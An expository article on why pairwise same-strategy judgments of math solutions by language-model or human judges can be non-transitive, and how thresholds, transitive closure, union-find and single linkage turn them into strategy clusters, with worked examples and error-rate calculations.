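# How clustering resolves non-transitive same-strategy judgments of math solutions

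## Same-strategy judgments and the groups they should form

Most math problems have more than one correct solution, and two solutions may use different ideas or differ only in wording or layout. To measure how many different ideas a language model (a program that produces text, like those behind chatbots) uses to solve a problem, researchers have it solve the problem many times, ask a judge which solutions share a strategy, and count the resulting groups. A strategy is the main mathematical idea that makes a solution work. The judge may be another language model, a trained classifier or a person.

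The judge often compares only two solutions at a time, so its answers can be inconsistent. It may find that A and B use the same strategy, and that B and C do, but that A and C use different ones. No grouping of the three solutions fits all three answers, so any clustering rule, meaning a procedure that turns pairwise answers into groups, must contradict at least one of them. Rules differ in which answers they contradict, so two research teams with the same solutions and the same judge can report different numbers of strategies.

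### Why researchers group solutions by strategy

One reason is to measure a model's range. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a hundred runs on one problem give a hundred texts, and a single run reveals little about what else the model could have done. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises range as the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, that number at N = 16 fell from about 2.30 to 1.79 after training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct final answers. The same training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on olympiad problems from 15% to 28%, so accuracy figures alone would not have shown the narrowing. The narrowing probably matters in practice, because in another of the paper's experiments, candidate sets that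 covered more approaches gave better final results than sets of equal size that covered fewer.

Once every solution has a group, it is easy to compute the expected number of correct strategies in a random draw of solutions. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) does this for 32 responses to each of 123 competition problems. If n of the 32 responses are correct and use a certain strategy, a random draw of k responses misses that strategy with probability C(32 − n, k) / C(32, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. The expected number of strategies in the draw is the sum, over all strategies, of one minus this probability. With k = 8, a strategy that four responses use adds about 0.70 to the total, and a strategy that a single response uses adds 0.25. The formula takes the groups as given, so errors in the grouping can make the result wrong.

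Other researchers have used such groupings to draw broader conclusions about models, and their results show that having many groups is not necessarily a good sign. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cluster a model's responses from pairwise judgments and compute the Shannon index, which grows with the number of groups and with how evenly the responses fill them. They found that Llama models kept a higher index than Qwen models but transferred less of what they learned to new problems. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Clarity*, divide the number of distinct methods by the number of correct solutions and find a similar contrast between the two families. They attribute much of the high ratio to invented steps and lucky right answers, which the judge had counted as separate methods.

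The second reason is training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a good answer by a score that rises with the share of the model's other answers that differ from it. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives extra reward to correct solutions with unusual strategies. A grouping error in training changes the reward, and so affects what the model learns.

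### What the judge decides

Comparing the texts directly, by shared words or by embeddings (lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers), would take less computation but works badly for math. Lee and colleagues took pairs of solutions with the same approach and lightly reworded them, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. On both kinds of measure, the rewording made these pairs less similar than pairs with different approaches. Solutions to the same problem also share a lot of text even when their approaches differ, because they restate the same conditions and format the same answer.

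In its simplest form, a same-strategy judge receives a problem and two solutions and answers "same" or "different". Lee and colleagues asked human annotators whether two correct solutions "use the same high-level mathematical approach", and told them to look at the tools, the set-up and the viewpoint. Seventeen annotators judged 80 pairs, with two annotators per pair, and the two agreed on 80% of the pairs. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) asks a language model a similar question and instructs it to ignore minor differences in wording or calculation. Sun and colleagues count two solutions as the same method if they use identical key theorems, formulas or logical strategies.

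Each of these questions concerns a single problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares models with human solvers, defines its strategy labels separately for each problem because a distinction that matters in one may not matter in another.

How finely the judge distinguishes strategies depends a good deal on its instructions. The clearest measurement comes from a biology study, *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study took hypotheses about biological mechanisms, replaced the first step in each causal chain, and had a language model judge whether the old and new versions described the same mechanism. The model labeled 38% of the pairs different without written criteria, and 96% with criteria that it had to apply step by step. The percentages would probably differ for math, but there is no obvious reason why a math judge would be unaffected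 by its instructions.

A judge may also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Researchers can record this variation as a similarity score from 0 to 1, such as the share of repeated calls in which the judge answers "same". A threshold turns scores back into answers. At a threshold of 0.5, every pair with a score of 0.5 or more counts as "same".

### When the answers define groups

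Write a ~ b when the judge calls solutions a and b the same. In mathematical terms ~ is a relation, which is just a specification of which pairs belong together and which do not. Three properties matter:

- A relation is reflexive if a ~ a for every a.
- It is symmetric if a ~ b always implies b ~ a.
- It is transitive if a ~ b and b ~ c together always imply a ~ c.

An equivalence relation, such as "born in the same year", is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (Evans, 2013) gives two relations that are reflexive and symmetric but not, in general, transitive. One relates students who have taken a course from the same professor, and the other relates whole numbers above 1 that share a factor greater than 1. For example, 2 and 6 share such a factor, as do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not.

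We can safely assume reflexivity for a strategy judge, since a solution uses the same strategy as itself. Symmetry can fail because a language model reads one solution before the other. When Byun and colleagues swapped the order of 180 pairs, 5 answers changed. A researcher can restore symmetry by asking in both orders and pooling the answers into one score for the pair. Transitivity has no similarly simple fix, because it depends on three answers, and the judge gave each of them without seeing the third solution.

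Researchers ultimately want a partition, which divides the solutions into groups so that each solution is in exactly one group. They treat each group as one strategy (a strategy cluster), and the number of groups is the strategy count. A partition fits the judgments if every pair of solutions within a group was judged "same" and every pair from different groups was judged "different".

If ~ is an equivalence relation, exactly one partition of the solutions fits the judgments. For each solution a, let [a] be the set of all solutions b with a ~ b.

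1. By reflexivity a is in [a], so every solution is in at least one of these sets.
2. Suppose [a] and [b] have a member c in common. Then a ~ c and b ~ c. Symmetry gives c ~ b, and transitivity gives a ~ b.
3. Now take any d in [b]. From a ~ b and b ~ d follows a ~ d, so d is in [a]. The same argument works with a and b exchanged, so [a] = [b].

Any two of these sets are therefore either identical or share no members, so the sets form a partition that fits the judgments. It is the only one, because a partition that fits must group a with exactly the solutions that match it, and that group is [a]. Under these conditions, clustering would involve no choice. One could pick any solution, group it with everything that matches it, and repeat with the rest.

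If the judgments contain even one non-transitive triple, no partition of the solutions can match every judgment. A non-transitive triple is a set of three solutions in which the judge labels two pairs "same" and the third pair "different", say A ~ B and B ~ C but not A ~ C. To match the first two judgments, a partition must put both A and C in B's group. B has only one group, so A and C end up together, which contradicts the third judgment. Adding more solutions doesn't remove the conflict, since it involves only these three.

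Three solutions form three pairs, each judged same or different, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers. Five of these patterns match the five ways to partition three solutions: all together, all apart, or any one of the three pairs together and the remaining solution alone. The other three patterns are non-transitive. With five solutions there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, but only 52 partitions. Consistency is therefore a strong demand on a judge that looks at pairs, though these counts don't predict how often conflicts occur, because a judge does not answer at random.

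Descriptions of clustering methods sometimes leave out the transitivity requirement. Li and colleagues, for example, train a classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent, and write that responses judged equivalent are clustered "to form a partition". Unless those judgments are transitive, the method also needs a rule for turning them into a partition.

### The similarity graph

A similarity graph makes conflicts easier to spot. Each solution is a point, and a line joins two points whenever the judge calls the solutions the same. Sameness is reflexive, so a point needs no line to itself. It is also symmetric, so the lines have no arrowheads.

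A partition fits every judgment if the graph has a line between every two solutions in the same group and no lines between groups. In a non-transitive triple, the judge matches one solution, called a bridge solution, with two others but tells those two apart, so the graph has only two of the three possible lines. A fitting partition exists exactly when the graph has no such triples, so checking for them is enough to determine whether one exists.

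### Five solutions to one problem

The problem is to find the minimum of f(x) = x² − 6x + 11 over the real numbers. The answer is 2, at x = 3. Suppose a model has produced five correct solutions:

- **S1** uses the discriminant. It sets x² − 6x + 11 = y and asks for which y the equation has a real root. That requires 36 − 4(11 − y) ≥ 0, hence y ≥ 2.
- **S2** completes the square: f(x) = (x − 3)² + 2, which is at least 2 and equals 2 at x = 3.
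- **S3** quotes the vertex formula x = −b/2a, gets x = 6/2 = 3, and computes f(3) = 2.
- **S4** sets the derivative 2x − 6 to zero, gets x = 3, and computes f(3) = 2.
- **S5** shows that f falls and then rises. It starts from f(u) − f(v) = (u − v)(u + v − 6). For u < v ≤ 3 both factors are negative, so f(u) > f(v). For 3 ≤ u < v only the first factor is negative, so f(u) < f(v). The lowest point is therefore at x = 3.

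Suppose also that a judge has compared each pair ten times, five times in each order. Each score below is the share of "same" answers for a pair. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **S2** | | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **S3** | | | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **S4** | | | | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, four of the ten pairs count as "same": S1 with S2, S2 with S3, S3 with S4, and S4 with S5. The similarity graph is a chain:

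S1 — S2 — S3 — S4 — S5

The five solutions form ten triples, three of which are non-transitive: (S1, S2, S3), (S2, S3, S4) and (S3, S4, S5). Their bridge solutions are S2, S3 and S4, respectively. The other seven triples contain at most one "same" pair, so they don't violate transitivity. Because of the three non-transitive triples, no partition of the five solutions fits all ten pairwise judgments.

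Each of the four "same" answers is understandable. For example, the equation in S1 is another way of writing (x − 3)² = y − 2, and its discriminant is 4(y − 2). S1 and S2 both exclude values below 2 because the square of a real number cannot be negative, so a judge that compares underlying reasons may well answer "same".

S2 completes the square for a particular quadratic, while S3 uses the vertex formula, which comes from doing the same calculation in general. Completing the square in ax² + bx + c, with a not zero, gives a(x + b/(2a))² plus a constant, so the vertex is at x = −b/(2a).

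S3 and S4 resemble each other in their steps. Both first find x = 3 and then substitute it into f. The derivative of ax² + bx + c is 2ax + b, which is zero at x = −b/2a, so S4 arrives at the formula that S3 quotes.

S4 and S5 both find the point where the function stops falling and starts to rise. Their algebra is also similar. Dividing f(u) − f(v) by u − v gives u + v − 6, which approaches 2u − 6, the derivative in S4, as v approaches u. A judge could reasonably describe S5 as the calculus argument without the limit.

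S1 and S5, the two ends of the chain, have much less in common. S1 determines which values of y the function can take, without considering where it rises or falls. S5 compares the function at two points and solves no equation. Of the pairs that fall short of a same-strategy judgment, S3 and S5 come closest, at 0.4. Both arguments depend on x = 3, but S3 gets that point from a formula, while S5 proves what the function does on either side of it.

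## Why the judgments fail to be transitive

Non-transitive triples have at least four causes. The judge may make random mistakes. It may apply a cut-off to similarity, which is a matter of degree, so that small differences add up along a chain. One solution may combine the ideas of two others. Or the judge may compare one pair in one respect, or at one level of detail, and the next pair in another. Random mistakes mostly average out if the judge answers the same question many times, but the other three causes can persist however often it answers.

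### Random error

Suppose three solutions to the example problem all complete the square. One writes x² − 6x + 11 as (x − 3)² + 2. Another substitutes t = x − 3 and gets t² + 2. A third splits 11 into 9 + 2 and uses the fact that x² − 6x + 9 is a perfect square. The judge should answer "same" for all three pairs. If it mistakes the substitution for a new idea in only one of the two comparisons that involve it, the triple is non-transitive.

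To calculate how often this would happen, let e be the probability that the judge is wrong about a pair, and assume that mistakes on different pairs are independent. A triple is non-transitive when exactly two of its three answers are "same".

- If all three solutions share a strategy, this takes exactly one mistake. There are three places for it, so the probability is 3e(1 − e)².
- If two solutions share a strategy and the third uses another, the correct answers are one "same" and two "different". The judge can get the "same" pair right and one of the other two wrong, with probability 2e(1 − e)². It can also get all three wrong, with probability e³.
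- If all three strategies differ, it takes exactly two mistakes, with probability 3e²(1 − e).

For a rough idea of e, the language-model judge of Lee and colleagues disagreed with the human labels on 15% of pairs, and on 2 of the 64 pairs (3%) where the annotators had agreed with each other. Those two error rates would give the following shares of non-transitive triples:

| Solutions that truly share a strategy | Formula | e = 0.03 | e = 0.15 |
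|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3e(1 − e)² | 8% | 33% |
| Two of the three | 2e(1 − e)² + e³ | 6% | 22% |
| None | 3e²(1 − e) | 0.3% | 6% |

Errors therefore cause the most conflict where solutions share a strategy, and a model's solutions do tend to share one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, gave GPT-4o-mini problems from AIME, an American math competition, and sampled 500 solutions to each. The most common strategy regularly had more than twice as many solutions as all the others together. Suppose two-thirds of a model's solutions use one strategy and a third use another. A random triple then has a 1/3 chance of sharing one strategy and a 2/3 chance of splitting two to one. With e = 0.15, about 26% of all triples would be non-transitive, even though the true partition has only two groups.

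The independence assumption is probably wrong, though, because a judge that misreads a solution once is likely to misread it again. If three solutions use the same strategy but the judge mistakenly decides that one differs from the other two, its answers are "same", "different" and "different". These answers are transitive even though two of them are wrong. So a judge can produce few conflicts and still be inaccurate, and the formulas are only a rough guide to real judges.

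*Anchor and Check* (2026) provides some direct evidence of wrong "same" judgments, though for short factual answers rather than math. The paper compares ways to reconcile the answers of several models, and it used a small language model to merge answers that imply each other. An audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8% were clearly wrong. The audit did not cover pairs that the model had kept apart, so the 8% is not an estimate of e.

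### Small differences that add up

Even a judge that never makes a random mistake can produce non-transitive triples if it has to turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. Consider the problem of showing that n⁵ and n always end in the same digit, or in other words that n⁵ − n is divisible by 10. Here are four correct solutions:

- **W1** works out the last digit of n⁵ for each of the ten possible last digits of n.
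- **W2** notices that replacing n by −n only changes the sign of n⁵ − n, so the digits d and 10 − d stand or fall together. It checks the six digits from 0 to 5.
- **W3** observes that n⁵ − n is always even, which leaves only divisibility by 5. Using the same sign trick, it checks the three remainders 0, 1 and 2.
- **W4** also observes that n⁵ − n is even, and then cites Fermat's little theorem, by which n⁵ − n is divisible by 5 for every whole number n. It checks no cases.

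Suppose the judge decides that two solutions use the same strategy whenever the numbers of cases they check differ by at most four. It matches W1 with W2, W2 with W3, and W3 with W4. But W1 and W4 differ by ten cases. One is an exhaustive check and the other appeals to a theorem, and hardly anyone would call those the same strategy, even though there is no obvious point between W1 and W4 where the strategy changes.

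In general, transitivity fails because distances can add up. Suppose the judge labels two solutions "same" whenever the distance between them is at most δ. If A is within δ of B, and B is within δ of C, then A and C can be up to 2δ apart. After k links, the ends can be up to kδ apart. Choosing a different δ helps only if the solutions fall into groups where every distance within a group is below δ and every distance between groups is above it.

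*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups short answers by meaning, acknowledges a version of this problem in an appendix. Having the same meaning is transitive, but the model that checks for it sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent, and the groups are then no longer uniquely determined. The paper found no noticeable problem in practice because most of its cases were clear cut. I would not expect the same for math solutions, which are much longer and can differ in many more ways.

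That is a guess about long solutions, since the paper tested only short answers.

### Solutions that combine two ideas

A bridge can also arise because a solution actually uses two strategies. In the running example, S2 completes the square and S4 sets the derivative to zero. A student might complete the square and then confirm the result with the derivative. This solution shares one idea with S2 and another with S4, although S2 and S4 have little in common.

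A measure called Reasoning Path Divergence, from the paper of the same name, shows the mechanism in numbers. It gives each pair of solutions a distance in three steps:

1. A language model summarises each solution as a list of three to five steps.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each step. The distance between two steps is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so steps with similar content have a distance near zero.
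3. For each step in the shorter list, the algorithm finds the nearest step in the longer list. The average of these smallest distances is the distance between the solutions.

If A has steps a₁, …, aₘ and B has steps b₁, …, bₙ, with m no larger than n, the formula is

D(A, B) = (1/m) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ).

Suppose the summaries are as follows:

- **S2:** complete the square; note that a square is never negative; state the minimum.
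- **S4:** take the derivative; set it to zero and solve; state the minimum.
- **Combined solution:** complete the square; note that a square is never negative; take the derivative; set it to zero and solve; state the minimum.

Every step of S2 reappears in the combined solution, so the distance between them is about zero. The same is true of S4. S2 and S4 share only their last step. If each of the other steps is 0.39 away from its nearest counterpart (an invented value), the distance between S2 and S4 is (0.39 + 0.39 + 0)/3 = 0.26. That would be large by the paper's standards. In one of its examples, a solution that multiplies out some polynomials in full is 0.259 away from one that multiplies only their constant terms, which is farther apart than about 87% of the pairs in the sample. With any cut-off between 0 and 0.26, the combined solution is judged to use the same strategy as S2 and the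 same strategy as S4, but S2 and S4 are judged to use different strategies.

The measure is meant to keep a solution close to a more detailed version of itself, so it checks whether either solution contains the other. This relation is not transitive, because B can contain both A and C when neither of those contains the other. Containment in a single direction is transitive (if B contains A and C contains B, then C contains A).

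The matching is also asymmetric because it runs from the shorter list to the longer one and ignores any extra steps in the longer list. The order of the two solutions doesn't matter when their lists differ in length, since the algorithm sorts them by length. When the lengths are equal, the algorithm starts from the first solution, so swapping the two can change the distance. Such ties must be common because there are only three possible lengths, so any four solutions include two of equal length. Averaging both directions would remove the dependence on order, but the bridge would remain. In the example, the combined solution would then be about 0.08 from both S2 and S4, still far below 0.26.

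The paper's data also suggest that graded likeness is a problem in practice. Across 8,986 pairs of solutions to 100 math problems, the paper found a continuous spread of distances, from subtle differences to substantial ones, with no clear gap that would make a cut-off easy to choose. However, the data are pooled across problems, so individual problems may still have gaps.

A better judge would not necessarily remove bridges of this kind, because it is equally reasonable to group the combined solution with S2 or with S4. Tagging it with both strategies would reflect this, but the result would no longer be a partition.

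### Comparisons in different respects or at different levels

S2, S3 and S4 in the running example form a non-transitive triple for another reason. A judge will match S2 with S3 if it looks at the underlying calculation, and S3 with S4 if it looks at the order of steps. S2 and S4 differ in both the calculation and the order of steps.

A precise definition of "same" can prevent this if the judge follows it. Lee and colleagues count two approaches as different if they diverge meaningfully in tools, set-up or viewpoint, so two solutions are the same only if they match in all three. If matching is transitive in each respect, it is also transitive in all three together. But if the judge looks only at the most striking respect for each pair, it in effect calls two solutions the same when they match in at least one respect, and that relation is not transitive. The word "meaningfully" also allows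 a cut-off within each respect, which could make matching in that respect non-transitive.

Something similar may happen when language models judge which documents are more relevant to a search query. For queries that need reasoning, *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links non-transitive judgments to the several valid ways a document can be relevant.

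The level of detail can shift in the same way. Wu and colleagues, who want models to spread their attempts evenly over strategies, distinguish two standards. Two solutions are coarse-grained equivalent if they follow the same high-level idea, even if they carry it out differently, and fine-grained equivalent only if their concrete steps are nearly the same. The coarse standard puts S1, S2 and S3 in one group because they all use algebra. The fine standard separates them because it treats using the discriminant, completing the square and quoting a formula as different strategies. Either standard gives a partition if applied consistently. But a judge that applies the coarse standard when comparing S1 with S2 and S2 with S3, and the fine standard when comparing S1 with S3, produces a non-transitive triple.

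Wu and colleagues define a strategy through a fine-grained equivalence relation, which has to be transitive, but they also allow steps to differ within "acceptable tolerance thresholds". Tolerated differences can add up, as with W1 to W4, so the relation need not be transitive even if the judge never changes its standard.

*Reasoning Path Divergence* provides some indirect evidence that the standard can shift with the prompt. Its researchers asked Qwen3-14B, an open language model, whether the solutions to each of 1,600 problems included at least two strategies. The model answered no for 58% of the problems, which leaves at most 42% with two or more. The researchers then drew 100 of these problems at random, picked the most distant pair of solutions for each using their measure, and asked the same model whether the two solutions used different strategies. It answered yes for 53%. The prompt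 for pairs included an instruction to assume a shared high-level strategy and look for differences within it, so the model probably applied a finer standard. Part of the gap could also come from chance, since the sample had only 100 problems, or from the model seeing the full solutions the second time.

### How repeated calls help

Researchers can test whether a conflict is just random error by asking the judge about each pair several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose three solutions share a strategy and the judge is wrong 15% of the time, independently on each call. With one call per pair, 33% of such triples are non-transitive. With five calls per pair, the majority is wrong about 2.7% of the time, and about 8% of triples are non-transitive. With nine calls, fewer than 2% are.

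With a stable bridge, the judge might match B with A in 95% of calls, B with C in 90%, and A with C in only 5%. More calls would then make the conflict more certain. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of how language models rank cases by priority, treats consistency within a run and variation between runs as independent properties. A judge's answers can therefore be the same in every run and still contradict each other within each run.

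The ten calls per pair in the running example are too few to settle close cases. S3 and S5 have a score of 0.4, which counts as "different". A judge equally likely to answer "same" or "different" on this pair would still answer "same" four or fewer times out of ten about 38% of the time. If the true rate is slightly above 0.5, S3, S4 and S5 all match and the conflict disappears. With 100 calls, a score of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so an even split would be unlikely. But sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, so it makes sense to reserve extra calls for pairs that are close to the threshold and part of a conflict.

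Repeating a call also can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge always mistakes a change of variables for a new strategy, the resulting conflict looks just like a stable bridge. Asking in both orders, rewording the question, or using a different judge can expose some of these mistakes. Repetition also requires that answers be able to vary between calls. At a temperature of zero, which removes most of a model's randomness, ten calls may return the same answer ten times.

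### What researchers have measured

The most direct evidence comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), though it concerns final answers rather than strategies. To get reference answers for newly written problems, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answer each problem eight times and looked for a majority. Because one answer can take several forms, such as −4ni and −4in, the same model also compared all 28 pairs of answers to each problem. It sometimes matched a first answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third, so the researchers had to repair the judgments before counting votes.

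Mathematical equality is transitive, so non-transitive judgments about it must include at least one mistake. Non-transitive judgments about strategy may not, because they can also come from a solution that truly bridges two strategies or from an unclear standard. The work shows that a capable model can make non-transitive judgments about math, but not how common they are when the question is about strategy.

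No published study appears to have measured that rate. It would be easy to compute from a full set of pairwise judgments by dividing the number of non-transitive triples by the total number of triples. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses the same kind of fraction to measure a different failure, cyclic preferences.

Non-transitive "same strategy" judgments differ from cyclic preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Those three preferences contradict each other because "better than" has a direction, whereas "same strategy" has none, so judging all three pairs "same" is consistent. A judge can also give non-transitive ties without ever producing a cycle. Suppose it scores each text from 0 to 100 and declares a tie when two scores differ by at most 5. If three texts score 50, 54 and 58, the judge ties the first with the second and the second with the third,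 but has a clear preference between the first and the third.

Published rates for cyclic and other non-transitive preferences vary a lot, partly because the studies count different things:

- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.
- Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the outputs of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% whether or not the models were similar.
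- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, give a figure of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that belong to a group connected by cycles. A single long cycle can draw in many responses, so the share of non-transitive triples could be far lower.

None of these figures can replace the missing rate for same-strategy judgments. Ties are a closer analogue, because "equally good", like "same strategy", is symmetric. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a violation when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. It also counts cycles, but most of the violations it found came from ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites 85–90% as the share of violations that ties cause.

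With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of the sets that Wang and colleagues tested contained a violation. Each set had four or five responses, so the rate per triple could be much lower. A set of four contains four triples, and if only one triple in each affected set had a violation, the rate per triple would be about 3.8%. The study's standard method also recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, so some recorded ties were inconsistent verdicts. When the researchers added up the judge's probabilities for each verdict over both orders and took the most likely verdict, the share of sets with a violation fell to 4.4%. Some of the non-transitivity therefore came from how the study turned the judge's output into verdicts, and the same could be true of strategy judgments.

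### Whether a true partition exists

If every set of solutions has a true partition into strategies, each non-transitive triple contains at least one mistaken judgment, and clustering is an attempt to recover the true groups. If there is no true partition, the groups depend partly on the clustering rule. Researchers who count strategies usually assume that a true partition exists. For example, Wu and colleagues define strategies as the equivalence classes of correct solutions with "equivalent semantics", which assumes transitivity.

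Formal logic offers some support for this view. Dag Prawitz's *Ideas and Results in Proof Theory* (1971) discusses the proposal that two formal derivations represent the same proof if certain standard simplifications connect them. This relation is transitive because one can follow the simplifications from A to B and then from B to C. But it was not designed to capture what a mathematician would call the main idea, and any definition based on chains of permitted changes faces the problem of W1 to W4. If each small change preserves the strategy, the whole chain does too, so checking ten cases would count as the same strategy as citing Fermat's theorem.

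There is no agreed test for whether two informal proofs are the same. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised the question in a 2007 blog post, *When are two proofs essentially the same?*, and explored it through examples without settling on a general definition.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to doubt that a general test exists. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that calling two things similar means little until we say in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may compare luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination or owner. They would sort the luggage differently, and none of them would be wrong. On this view, the question of whether S3 belongs with S2 or S4 has no answer until someone specifies which similarities count.

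Goodman also pointed out that likeness between pairs doesn't guarantee a feature common to the whole group. Imagine three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, one solution might combine algebra with calculus, another calculus with geometry, and a third geometry with algebra. A judge that looks for a shared idea would answer "same" for all three pairs. These answers are transitive and put the solutions in one cluster, even though there is no idea that all three solutions share.

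Goodman's argument is less damaging if researchers decide in advance which features of the solutions to compare. If each feature has clear-cut values, as the main theorem used does, grouping solutions with identical values produces a partition. The solutions and the list of features together determine the number of strategies, and another reasonable list may give a different number. If the instruction is only to compare "the main idea", the case for a single true partition seems weak.

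In *Identity and Discrimination* (1990), Timothy Williamson, also a philosopher, considered relations that ought to be transitive but are not. He explored replacing such a relation with an equivalence relation as close to it as possible. One option is to keep every "same" answer and add only those that transitivity requires. There is always exactly one way to do this, and in the running example it puts all five solutions in one group.

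The other option is to keep every "different" answer and give up as few "same" answers as possible, in the sense that no further groups could be merged without contradicting a "different" answer. This usually has several solutions. In the running example there are three:

- {S1, S2}, {S3, S4}, {S5}
- {S1, S2}, {S3}, {S4, S5}
- {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5}

Each grouping has three strategies and separates two of the four pairs that the judge called "same." The groupings differ in which solutions they put together, and the ten yes-or-no answers provide no basis for choosing among them.

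## Thresholds and linkage rules

Williamson's first option keeps every "same" judgment. The result, called the transitive closure, puts two solutions in one cluster whenever a chain of "same" judgments connects them, so the strategy count in the running example is 1.

### Computing the transitive closure

The union-find algorithm computes the transitive closure. Each solution stores a pointer to itself or to another solution in its group. Following the pointers from any solution leads to the group's representative, the one member that points to itself.

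1. At the start, every solution points to itself and is a group of its own.
2. For each pair that the judge called "same", the program follows the pointers from both solutions to their representatives.
3. If the representatives differ, the program makes one of them point to the other, which joins the two groups. If they are identical, nothing changes.
4. After the last pair, each remaining group is a strategy cluster.

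In the running example, the program starts with the pair S1 and S2 and makes S2 point to S1. For the pair S2 and S3, it follows the pointer from S2 to S1 and makes S3 point to S1. S4 and S5 join the group in the same way. Each join lowers the number of groups by one, so four joins turn five groups into one. Taking the pairs in another order may change the pointers but not the groups.

Clustering takes negligible computing time compared with the judge calls. A researcher who wants only the transitive closure can also use union-find to reduce the number of calls, by skipping any pair whose solutions are already in the same group. If sixteen solutions all match, this takes as few as 15 calls instead of 120. Skipping these pairs doesn't change the clusters, but it can hide conflicts between judgments. In the running example, the researcher would not learn that the judge considers S1 and S5 different.

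### Single linkage and the weakest link

Linkage rules work from the scores themselves, whereas transitive closure needs yes-or-no answers. They start with every solution in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two clusters with the highest score between them, until no score between clusters reaches the threshold. The rules differ in how they calculate the score between two clusters from the scores of pairs with one solution in each. Single linkage uses the highest of those pair scores.

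At a fixed threshold t, single linkage gives the transitive closure, meaning that two solutions share a cluster exactly when a chain of pairs scoring at least t connects them. Each merge requires a pair scoring at least t, so such chains connect all the solutions within a cluster. Merging continues until no pair scoring at least t links two clusters, so no chain connects solutions in different clusters.

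There is also a formula for this. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, study how to revise degrees of belief so that the resulting decisions obey given logical rules. Their principle is that a conclusion deserves at least as much belief as the weakest of the premises that imply it. Transitivity is a rule of this kind: "x is the same as y" and "y is the same as z" together imply "x is the same as z". Applying the principle again and again carries belief along chains of any length. If s(x, y) is the original score, the revised score is

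s\*(x, y) = max over all chains from x to y of (min of s over the links in the chain).

In words, a chain is as strong as its weakest link, and a pair gets the strength of its best chain. For S1 and S5 the direct link has a score of 0. The chain through S2, S3 and S4 has links of 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, so its strength is 0.6, and no other chain does better. The revised scores for the whole example are as follows:

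| | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **S2** | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **S3** | | | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **S4** | | | | 0.9 |

Unlike the original scores, the revised scores give a partition at every threshold. Joining the best chain from x to y with the best chain from y to z produces a route from x to z. If the route passes through a solution twice, cutting out the loop cannot make its weakest link weaker. Hence s\*(x, z) is at least the smaller of s\*(x, y) and s\*(y, z), and if both of those reach the threshold, so does s\*(x, z). Of all revisions that satisfy this inequality without lowering any score, this one raises the scores the least.

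Even so, it can raise a score a lot. All ten judge calls on S1 and S5 returned "different", but single linkage at a threshold of 0.5 puts them in one cluster.

### How one wrong "same" joins two strategies

Suppose sixteen solutions to a problem truly use two strategies, eight solutions each. There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs with one solution from each group, and single linkage joins the groups if the judge wrongly answers "same" for even one of them. If each pair independently has a 2% chance of this error, the groups are joined with probability 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. The researcher would then usually report one strategy instead of two.

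Single linkage is more likely to wrongly merge two strategies when more solutions are sampled, even though a larger sample should make a strategy count more trustworthy. At the same error rate, two groups of four would merge about 28% of the time and two groups of sixteen about 99% of the time.

Taking the majority of five calls per pair would cut the 73% to about 0.5% if errors are independent across calls. The groups would still be joined if a solution in one were consistently judged to use the same strategy as a solution in the other.

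False "different" answers, by contrast, hardly affect single linkage, because each solution in a large group is linked to many others. Even if the judge wrongly answered "different" for 30% of the pairs in a group of eight, the group would split only about 0.2% of the time.

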